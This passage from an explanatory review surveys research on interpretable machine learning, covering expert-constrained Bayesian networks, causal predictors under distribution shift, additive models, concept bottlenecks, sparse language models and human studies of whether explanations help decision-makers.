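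The hybrid network scored about 2.5 points lower in accuracy and 0.04 lower in AUC than the data-driven network, which is a better measure of the medical structure's effect. The two networks differ in more than their graphs, however, because the hybrid also combines its risk factors with a hand-designed formula. The scores are consistent with a test set of 449 patients, of whom the data-driven network classified 352 correctly and the hybrid network 341. A gap of 11 patients in a single random split could be largely chance. The hybrid network found nine more of the patients with the condition but raised 20 more false alarms.

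Nzomo and Moodley prefer the hybrid network because its structure matches medical knowledge, which they think makes it easier to understand. They describe the data-driven network as overfitted to the hospital's data, with some arrows pointing the wrong way. But overfitting normally lowers accuracy on new cases, and this network had the highest accuracy on patients outside its training data. A reversed arrow doesn't necessarily harm prediction either, though it would mislead a doctor who read it causally.

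The data-driven network may still rely on patterns peculiar to one hospital, such as how its doctors record diagnoses. The researchers did not use records from another hospital, which they would need to test this. They also did not ask any doctors which network was easier to understand.

### Constraints from experts

Experts' knowledge can also improve predictions. In *ExpertBayes*, Almeida, Ferreira and colleagues (2014) describe a program that starts from a hand-drawn network, tries adding, removing or reversing one arrow at a time, and keeps the change that classifies the most training cases correctly. They compared its networks with the originals and with two learned from data, one of which turned out to be naive Bayes every time. The table gives the percentage of test cases that each classified correctly, and the last column shows the result of always giving the more common answer.

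| Dataset | Patients | Hand-drawn network | ExpertBayes | Naive Bayes | TAN | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 496 | 74 | 76 | 74 | 71 | 71 |
| Breast cancer 1 | 100 | 49 | 63 | 59 | 57 | 55 |
| Breast cancer 2 | 241 | 49 | 64 | 80 | 79 | 63 |

On the first breast cancer dataset, ExpertBayes raised the accuracy of the experts' network from 49% to 63% by changing the network, which loosened the experts' constraint. The original network did worse than calling every case malignant. ExpertBayes also beat the two networks learned from data, by four and six percentage points, which is better evidence for the value of expertise. But Almeida and colleagues caution that one of the recorded variables is highly correlated with the diagnosis, and that ExpertBayes found a network that uses this correlation.

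On the second breast cancer dataset, the researchers drew the starting network themselves, based on the experts' version. A single change was not enough to repair this poor structure, and naive Bayes beat the refined network by 16 points.

Experts can also constrain the direction of an effect without specifying its size. Wittig and Jameson (2013), in *Exploiting Qualitative Knowledge in the Learning of Conditional Probabilities of Bayesian Networks*, first published in 2000, fixed the arrows and added rules such as "a second task never lowers a person's mental load". Their algorithm searches for the probabilities θ that maximise

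ln P(data | θ) − w × violation(θ)

where the violation term adds up how far the tables break the rules, and w sets the penalty. This helps most with variables that nobody can observe directly, such as mental load, because many different tables can fit the observed data about equally well.

The experiment used artificial data from two known networks. Each network was trained from ten random starting points, with and without the rules. For the first network, with 1,000 training cases, the rules improved the fit to new data in eight of ten runs and closed on average 9% of the gap to the true network's fit. For the second, with 200 cases, they improved the fit in all ten runs and closed 57% of the gap.

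The rules were true by construction, so the experiment shows only how correct rules can help. Much of the benefit came from preventing overfitting during long training. In the run illustrated for the second network, training without the rules could have reached the best fit if the researchers had known exactly when to stop.

Experts' structures can also look better than they are if experts supply the answers used to test them. *A Case Study in Knowledge Discovery and Elicitation* (Nicholson, Boneh and colleagues, 2013; originally 2001) describes networks built to diagnose why schoolchildren misjudge decimals. Some children, for example, think 0.35 is larger than 0.4 because 35 is larger than 4. With probabilities learned from data, the experts' structure matched the experts' own classification of students in 97.63% of cases, compared with 92.63% for a structure learned freely from the same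 data. But both networks predicted students' actual answers correctly 89% of the time. The experts' structure was closer to how the experts think, which matters to a teacher reading it.

Assumptions about the shape of a distribution can also reduce accuracy. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (Rabaey, Tench and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier model that represented doctors' notes as lists of numbers and assumed that these followed a bell-shaped distribution for each symptom. The assumption was too strict and made the model perform poorly. The paper's newer design keeps the arrows that experts drew between diseases and symptoms, but uses a neural network to process the notes.

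### Do causal features survive a change of setting?

One argument for accepting lower accuracy is that a causal model should predict more reliably under distribution shift. If smoking causes a disease through the same biological mechanism everywhere, a predictor based on smoking should work in a new hospital, while one based on local testing habits may not.

The formal version of this argument concerns the worst case. Suppose a model uses all the direct causes of an outcome, and the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same. If the features can otherwise change by any amount, no predictor has a lower maximum error than the one based on the causal mechanism. Another predictor may still have a lower error after an ordinary change.

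Nastl and Hardt tested the idea in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several groups or settings, so they could train models on some and test them on others. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features by their causal relation to the outcome. For diabetes, the causal features included education and former smoking. A broader "arguably causal" set added features such as obesity and diet, which diabetes can also affect. High blood pressure and heart disease counted as anti-causal, because diabetes contributes to them.

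Models using all the features were more accurate than the causal models in every task, in both the original and the new settings, and their accuracy fell no further when the setting changed. The broader causal set did better than the narrow one, and adding anti-causal features to the narrow set improved accuracy in new settings. Training methods designed to find stable causal relations did no better than ordinary training on the causal features.

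The causal sets were often tiny. For predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt classed only 5 of 7,491 features as clearly causal, so models using all the features were unsurprisingly more accurate. The drop in accuracy between settings is a fairer test of stability, and the causal models had no advantage there either. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, but they conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind and that advocates of causal methods should produce real datasets on which the methods succeed.

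Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the study did not test what the theory describes. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many features labelled causal related to the outcome differently in different settings, while many other features had stable relations with it. Either the labels were wrong or the records left out common causes. This explains the result, but the advice to use causal features is still unreliable in practice, because specialists' best judgement was not enough to identify stable predictors and an analyst with data from only one setting cannot check which relations will change.

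Their artificial example shows when the causal predictor wins. A simplified version has one causal feature x and one other feature r:

y = x + s × r + noise

The number s controls how r is related to the outcome. Suppose s is 1 in the training data, the two features are independent, and both features and the noise have a variance of 1. With plenty of data, the model with both features learns to predict x + r, and the causal model learns to predict x. In a new setting, where s may be different, the average squared error is 1 + (1 − s)² for the model with both features and 1 + s² for the causal model.

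| Relation of r to the outcome in the new setting | Error using both features | Error using only the causal feature |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (s = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Half as strong (s = 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Gone (s = 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Reversed (s = −1) | 5 | 2 |

Dropping r helps only if its relation to the outcome weakens by more than half. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that causal features did better only after a strong shift.

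Later researchers have mostly looked for ways to use causal knowledge without discarding other features. *CAFE* (2026) treats an approximate causal graph as a preference when constructing new features. On American census data, its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A rival method that relied on correlations did worse than the raw features in two of the three cases. These tests, run by CAFE's developers, compare ways of constructing features, so they do not contradict the finding that restricting a model to causal features reduces accuracy.

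*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) restricts its model to variables that an algorithm identified as direct causes. It reports high accuracy on patients aged 76 and over after training on younger ones, but acknowledges that the excluded variables may contain information that the causal ones lack.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, consider an analyst who has plenty of old data and a few labelled cases from the new setting. Her causal knowledge gives her several candidate models. For skin cancer, one might use only the causes, while another adds a symptom that may or may not look the same in the new population. For linear regression, they prove that the new cases can identify the best candidate if its error is lower than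 the others' by more than roughly

log(number of candidates) / (number of new cases)

This also requires enough old data and some limit on how much the features change. If the gap is smaller, no algorithm can reliably identify the best candidate. Large shifts produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new setting differs greatly from the old one.

### When to expect a constraint to help

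In a stable setting, whether a constraint helps or hurts accuracy depends mainly on the amount of data. In linear regression, each extra parameter adds roughly σ²/n to the average squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of training cases. Suppose σ² is 1, and leaving out 20 weak features would raise the lowest possible error by 0.05. Estimating their weights adds about 20/n. This is 0.1 with 200 cases, so leaving the features out gives a lower error, but only 0.01 with 2,000 cases, so it is better to keep them. The two increases in error are equal at 400 cases.

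A true constraint adds nothing to the first source of error, so it should be harmless with enough data and helpful with little data. A rule that risk never falls with age is safer than a rule that fixes how fast risk rises, because it is more likely to be true. The published risk figures in the atrial fibrillation study were the less safe kind of constraint.

An analyst who expects a shift also has to consider which relations will change. For example, pneumonia patients with asthma had a low death rate because they received intensive care. A hospital that plans to use the model to decide who gets that care has reason to drop asthma as a predictor, even though keeping it would make the model more accurate on the old records.

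## Interpretable models against black boxes on tables, images and text

The readable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records was a generalised additive model, or GAM. A GAM has no arrows, unlike a Bayesian network or a causal graph. Its structural constraint is that each feature affects the prediction through its own curve, and the model adds up the results:

g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

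Here p is the predicted probability, β₀ is a constant, each f is a curve learned from data, and g is usually the log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. Suppose β₀ is −3, and the curves give a 70-year-old 0.9 for her age, 2.1 for low oxygen, 0.5 for her cough and −0.2 for her normal temperature. The sum is 0.3, which corresponds to a risk of 57%. A doctor can plot every curve and read off every contribution, so the explanation is exact.

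The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM from Microsoft Research. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) describe its training algorithm in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*. The algorithm takes each feature in turn, fits a small decision tree to the current errors using only that feature, and adds the result to the feature's curve. It repeats this cycle many times. It also looks for pairs of features that matter jointly and adds a term for each pair. The final curves are averages over several models, each trained on a different subsample of the data.

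Pair terms don't help when three or more features interact. Suppose a patient has a disease exactly when an odd number of three signs are present, and all eight combinations of signs are equally common. Knowing one or two of the signs leaves the probability of disease at 50%, so a GAM fitted to many such records would learn flat curves and predict 50% for everyone. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes the general point that GAMs lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among many features, though it finds them competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones.

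A decision tree can represent the three-sign disease with eight leaves, one for each combination. A sparse tree keeps the number of leaves low by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth adding. Most programs choose the questions in a tree one at a time, which can produce a larger tree than necessary. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer algorithm, GOSDT, that finds provably optimal trees for yes-or-no features. Its trees are smaller and about as accurate.

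### Additive models on tables

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of generalised additive model (GAM) with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They did 68,500 runs, about 245 for each model on each dataset, to search for good settings and cross-validate the results by rotating which data they used for training and testing. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

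This conclusion rules out the idea that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but a GAM could still be less accurate than a black box on many individual datasets. One of the researchers, Mathias Kraus, also helped to develop IGANN, a GAM built from small neural networks. According to Billa and colleagues, IGANN and the EBM best combined accuracy and interpretability in the comparison.

Scores on individual datasets show the size of the differences better. The table shows AUC figures that Liyanage and Thayasivam took from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that implements the EBM. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

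| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The EBM matches or beats the black boxes on all three datasets, but these figures come from its developers. When Liyanage and Thayasivam trained it with the default settings, they got almost the same scores for income and fraud but only 0.887 for heart disease, lower than the documentation's score for logistic regression. The heart disease dataset is the smallest, so differences of this size are probably due to chance.

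Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, a systematic review of papers that had tried both kinds of model on real tables. They found that GAMs remained competitive, especially with smaller datasets, and that the difference in performance is modest for many applications.

Whether a loss of accuracy is modest depends on the stakes. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older analysis in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose guessing is right 50% of the time and a complex model 95%. A simple model with 90% of the complex model's improvement over guessing is right 90.5% of the time, so it makes nearly twice as many errors.

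### Pretrained models for tables

Interpretable models for tables were usually compared with black boxes such as XGBoost, but pretrained tabular models, also called tabular foundation models, are now strong competitors to XGBoost and similar programs. A pretrained tabular model is a neural network that has already learned from many other tables. In the most common design, the user gives it the training cases and a new case together, and it predicts the answer without further training. The prediction depends on all those cases through millions of parameters, so a person cannot follow it.

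*TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets, selected from 1,053 candidates, in about 25 million runs. Pretrained models for small datasets and some newer neural networks performed at least as well as boosted trees. The benchmark covers small and medium tables whose training and test cases come from the same population, so it does not measure performance under distribution shift. Pretrained models have since become standard in such comparisons, and make up seven of the 23 models in *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables.

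Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a third-party leaderboard, lists a tuned EBM in 16th place and XGBoost in 13th. It puts the price of the EBM's interpretability at about 160 Elo points relative to LightGBM, another program that builds boosted trees. Elo ratings come from chess and summarise how often one competitor beats another. On the usual scale, a gap of 160 points means that the stronger model wins with probability

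1 / (1 + 10^(−160/400)) ≈ 0.72

An Elo gap does not measure the size of each win. LightGBM could beat the EBM on 72% of datasets by only 0.002 in AUC each time, which would raise its leaderboard rank but hardly matter to a hospital. The ranking is therefore consistent with the small differences in the other studies.

In a test by the industry analyst AIMultiple, the best pretrained model had an average AUC of 0.937 on tables of up to 1,000 rows containing only numbers, compared with 0.912 for logistic regression. On tables that also contained categories, logistic regression fell to 0.775. On medium mixed tables, the best pretrained model scored 0.855 and the best older method 0.834. This is a single test by a commercial publisher, and logistic regression is a weak representative of interpretable models because it cannot fit curves. Still, the evidence that GAMs match black boxes comes mostly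 from comparisons with older methods, so GAMs may not match the newest ones.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin's main reason for expecting an accurate interpretable model to exist concerns the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If F is the class of models under consideration and f_best is the most accurate of them,

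Rashomon set = all f in F with error(f) ≤ error(f_best) + ε

where ε is a loss of accuracy small enough to ignore. If the best model is wrong in 20% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 21%.

Rudin argues that this set is often large, and that a large set is likely to contain at least one simple model. If each model independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being simple, a set of 100 would have about a 10% chance of containing a simple one, and a set of 10,000 would almost certainly contain one. Researchers can use the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models in F that belong to the set, to estimate whether a simple model is likely to exist before they search for it.

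In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) reply that the argument depends on two assumptions, and that Rudin gives no rigorous reason to accept either. The first is that Rashomon sets are usually large. This is more plausible when outcomes are hard to predict. For example, whether someone is arrested within two years depends on many things that aren't in any record, so even the best model makes many errors, and other models can easily come close to its accuracy.

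The second assumption, that large sets contain simple models, can fail because the members are not independent draws. Suppose a disease is present when a patient has an odd number of ten signs, all combinations are equally common, and F consists of decision trees. Many trees predict the disease perfectly, since adding irrelevant splits to a tree doesn't change its predictions. But each needs at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, because the diagnosis is unknown until all ten signs have been checked. An analyst who allowed formulas that count signs would find a simple model, "an odd number of signs". Whether the set has a simple member therefore depends partly on which forms of model the analyst includes.

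Crook and colleagues add that trees and similar models become hard to read as they grow, and that a simple model can be hard to find even when it is proven to exist. Finding an optimal decision tree, for example, is NP-hard. Billa and colleagues tested interpretable methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes, and found that models designed to be as small as possible took much longer to train. For numerical outcomes, EBMs and programs that search for a short formula usually did best. For yes-or-no outcomes, no ranking was stable and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would do best, so an analyst has to try several.

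Time and expertise can improve either kind of model, so Crook and colleagues argue that a year spent designing an interpretable model should be compared with a year spent explaining a black box. They agree with Rudin that high-stakes decisions justify the effort of designing an interpretable model, but disagree about how often it succeeds. They also cite the fact that Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests as evidence that it is faithful, though passing those tests proves little.

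A black box can also help train an interpretable model. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) worked with logic networks, in which each unit applies a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", to two inputs. These networks are less accurate than ordinary neural networks on several datasets, partly because they are hard to train. Suh and Jha first trained an ordinary network as a teacher, then trained the logic network to match both the correct answers and the teacher's probabilities. The probabilities carry more information than the labels, since two patients labelled "disease" might have predicted risks of 55% and 95%.

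On 20 tabular tasks, this improved accuracy by up to 15%, and some logic networks were more accurate than their teacher models, though the benefit varied between datasets. These results come from the method's developers and don't show whether a person could follow a logic network with hundreds of units.

### Naming concepts in images

Crook and colleagues' strongest examples are images and language. Researchers spent decades designing features for these tasks by hand, but neural networks that learned their own features did much better. People reason about images in terms of things like bones and shadows, but the inputs are pixels, and nobody has managed to describe every useful pattern in terms of pixels.

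*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin led, maintains that many interpretable designs for images do not sacrifice accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. Among the designs it cites is the concept bottleneck model, which lets a neural network process the pixels but makes it report its findings in human terms. One part of the model predicts named concepts, such as "white patch in the lung" and "fluid around the lung". A second part predicts the label using only those concepts, often as a weighted sum:

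image → concepts → label

The training images need a correct answer for every concept as well as for the label. If the two parts train together, the software minimises

error in the label + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. A doctor can check the concepts against the image, correct any that are wrong, and see how the diagnosis changes. The first part is still a black box, so she can't see why the model thinks there is a patch.

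How much accuracy is lost depends on the list of concepts. Suppose two diseases each account for 10% of X-rays and have the same value for every concept. A model that records only "yes" or "no" for each concept must give both diseases the same label, so it misclassifies at least 10% of all X-rays, however well it detects the concepts. Adding a concept that distinguishes the diseases would help, but more data would not. The survey's claim can therefore hold for tasks whose concepts experts know well and fail for tasks whose concepts are less well known.

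Most concept bottleneck models pass on probabilities, which can carry information beyond the named concept, a problem called leakage. Suppose portable X-ray machines are used for the sickest patients, and the network learns to give a patch a score of 0.91 on images from an ordinary machine and 0.99 on images from a portable one. Both scores mean "patch present", but the part of the model that predicts risk can learn to predict a high risk only above 0.95. The model then regains some accuracy by using the type of machine, while its explanation includes only the patch. If a doctor confirms the patch on an image from an ordinary machine and sets its score to 1, the prediction jumps to high risk even though she has added no new information.

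An analyst can test for leakage by rounding every predicted concept to 0 or 1 and checking whether accuracy falls, though rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty about the concepts. Training the concept predictor on the concepts alone avoids rewarding it for encoding extra information about the label, but its probabilities may still carry some by accident. Leakage also makes it harder to claim that a bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy, because a model can match a black box by using the leaked information as well as the concepts.

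Some later designs put the unnamed information in a separate channel. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for generative models, with a training penalty that discourages the unnamed channel from duplicating the named concepts. A user can then see how much of an output depends on information outside those concepts.

### Language models with readable concepts

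In an August 2026 paper, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs apply the bottleneck idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that generates text by filling in hidden words, several at a time. Co-author Julius Adebayo led the earlier randomisation tests of saliency maps.

They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, then used it to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. The concept module sits between the main network and the final layer that chooses words. In simplified form, the score for a possible next word w is

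score(w) = Σ cₖ × (vₖ · W_w) + u · W_w

where cₖ is the activity of concept k, vₖ is the direction that represents it inside the model, u is the part that no concept covers, and W_w holds the output weights for the word. Each term in the sum is a concept's exact contribution to the score, and a user can strengthen or suppress a concept by changing its activity.

The model can also trace its output to words in the prompt and to similar training data. The software scores a prompt word by hiding it and measuring the effect on the output. This avoids the problem with grey patches in photographs, because the model's training included hidden words throughout.

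A user can fully follow only the last step of the computation. She might see that a "cardiology" concept made the word "heart" more likely, but she cannot follow how a network of billions of parameters computed that concept's activity. The unnamed part u can also carry information, though Madsen and colleagues report that more of each prediction goes through named concepts in larger models.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times more computing power in training. That extra computing power may account for some or all of the gap, and the other models also differed in their data and design, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. Madsen and colleagues ran a better test by comparing models with and without the concept module, for two types of language model over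 a thousandfold range of computing power. They found that the module reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as scale increased. All these results are the developers' own, and the largest AI models are far bigger than any they trained.

### Language models with few connections

OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model's computation itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the numbers that connect one internal unit to another, to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

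They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do the task well with all other units fixed at their average activity. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the units in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the models did depend on those units.

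One circuit uses 12 units and nine connections to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and a later part of the model copies the type to the end of the text. A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The model did make this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Examining the circuit's structure revealed a failure that typical examples would not have shown.

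The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and chose them because they looked simple. Circuits for harder tasks contained units that did several jobs at once. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up that includes OpenAI's model, found that a substantial share of that model's surviving weights each had an interpretable role, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

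The computational overhead is much higher than for Steerling-8B. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability. They had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

They therefore also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with connecting layers that translate each model's internal activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect. Used this way, the sparse model is a post-hoc explanation of the ordinary one, and researchers have to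 test its faithfulness as they would for any other post-hoc explanation.

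## What explanations do for the people who use them

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still not help the person reading it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to study people using it, and few do. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability (0.7%) included a study with people. Their keyword search may have missed some, but even ten times as many would be only 7%.

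### Four outcomes

Suppose a hospital adds explanations to its pneumonia network. It could judge them by four outcomes:

- Doctors like the explanations and rate them as clear, useful or trustworthy.
- Doctors can predict what the network will return for a new patient.
- Doctors make more correct decisions than they did with the prediction alone.
- Doctors notice when the network is wrong and overrule it.

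In their studies of Bayesian network explanations, Butz et al. and Sevilla et al. measured only the first of these outcomes. An explanation can improve one outcome and not the others. Doctors can even make better decisions on average while getting worse at noticing mistakes.

For example, suppose the network is right about 90% of patients. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 90% of its correct predictions and overrules half of its wrong ones, so the share of patients she gets right is

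0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 86%

The explanations make her trust the network more. She now accepts 98% of its correct predictions but overrules only 20% of its wrong ones:

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 90.2%

A trial would show that the explanations improved her decisions. But if the hospital starts receiving a different kind of patient, and the network is right about only 60% of them, she will be right 66.8% of the time with explanations and 74% without them. Researchers call the tendency to follow wrong predictions over-reliance.

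### Guessing apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people, recruited online, estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same prediction. Only the presentation of the model varied. It used either two features or all eight, and people saw either its formula or a black box. The two-feature formula was

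price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions (p < 0.001). They also rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. But on typical apartments, their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than the estimates of people who had the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). They would have done better to follow the model, which was more accurate on average than the people using it.

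The last two apartments tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. One was an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula values it at about $1.5 million, including $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who saw a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who had a black box (p = 0.003). The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction, but people who saw a formula made larger errors in estimating the actual price.

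The second experiment, with 750 people, used prices divided by ten in case New York's high prices had confused participants. The results were much the same. In both experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This allowed the researchers to calculate

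weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

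Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd apartments, and that people who committed to their own estimate first had looked more carefully. In the fourth experiment, they warned half of the 800 participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again stayed closer to the wrong predictions than people who did not see it (p < 0.001). With the warning, this difference was no longer significant, and both groups corrected the model more.

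These are large, randomised experiments with hypotheses registered in advance, and the harmful effect of the formula appeared in three of the four. They are good evidence that showing people how a model works doesn't necessarily help them catch its mistakes. But the participants were members of the public working with one kind of model, and doctors or loan officers who used the same model every day might learn its weaknesses.

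The formula did help the researchers find mistakes. They read it, noticed that it would overvalue bathrooms, and designed the odd apartments around that flaw. They had time to study the model itself, while the participants had to judge one apartment after another.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested heat maps on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in a randomised experiment published in 2023. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

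Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, then six with it. A reasonably accurate model made the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age, so its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

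Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from this baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may therefore have done nothing or prevented more than half of the loss, but they clearly did not prevent all of it. The extra 1.5 points with the standard model is also uncertain because the two intervals overlap heavily.

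According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the loss of accuracy without heat maps came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed more diseases the patients did not have. Jabbour told the publication that the team had made the faults obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

The heat maps showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. To benefit, a clinician had to see that the highlighted bones had nothing to do with pneumonia, conclude that the prediction was unreliable, and set it aside. A heat map can pass a faithfulness test without leading a clinician to do any of this. Clinicians might be more careful with real patients than in an online survey, though they would also have less time.

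### Explanations compared with predictions alone

If a trial compares people who have explained predictions with people who have no AI, any benefit may come from the predictions rather than the explanations. Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, pooled experiments on classification tasks and found that people did better with explained AI, but the explanations were not the decisive reason. The type of explanation made little difference, while the effect of explanations varied with the studies' risk of bias. A later meta-analysis by Haag (2026) covers 4,589 participants.

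*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that AI predictions raised clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on patients with and without the disease, from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased clinicians' trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy further (p = 0.34). Although the predictions improved average accuracy, 31 of the 109 clinicians did worse with them.

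*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it could also be due to practice, because the surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence.

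Explanations have helped in some experiments. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two studies in which people classified texts with AI assistance. All three types of explanation reliably helped people detect deceptive texts, but added little when people judged the sentiment of reviews. The paper estimates that making full use of the information in the texts could raise accuracy by roughly 10% for deception and 15% for sentiment, compared with seeing only the prediction.

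Hatherley and colleagues cite two further results in defence of post-hoc explanations. Senoner and colleagues found that explanations made clinicians working with AI more accurate, and Wang and Yin found in 2021 that explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its input. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that explanations can help under some conditions. They also argue that over-reliance is not limited to post-hoc explanations. The apartment experiments support this, since people followed a model's mistakes more closely when they could read its formula.

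The newer evidence is therefore consistent with the small and uncertain benefit that Jabbour and colleagues found for heat maps with an accurate model. It is less informative about biased models, because an average over mostly correct predictions is a poor measure of how people handle wrong ones.

### What researchers usually measure

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support. More than 80% used post-hoc methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, and the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and diagnostic confidence, but often added to their mental workload and did not match how they reason.

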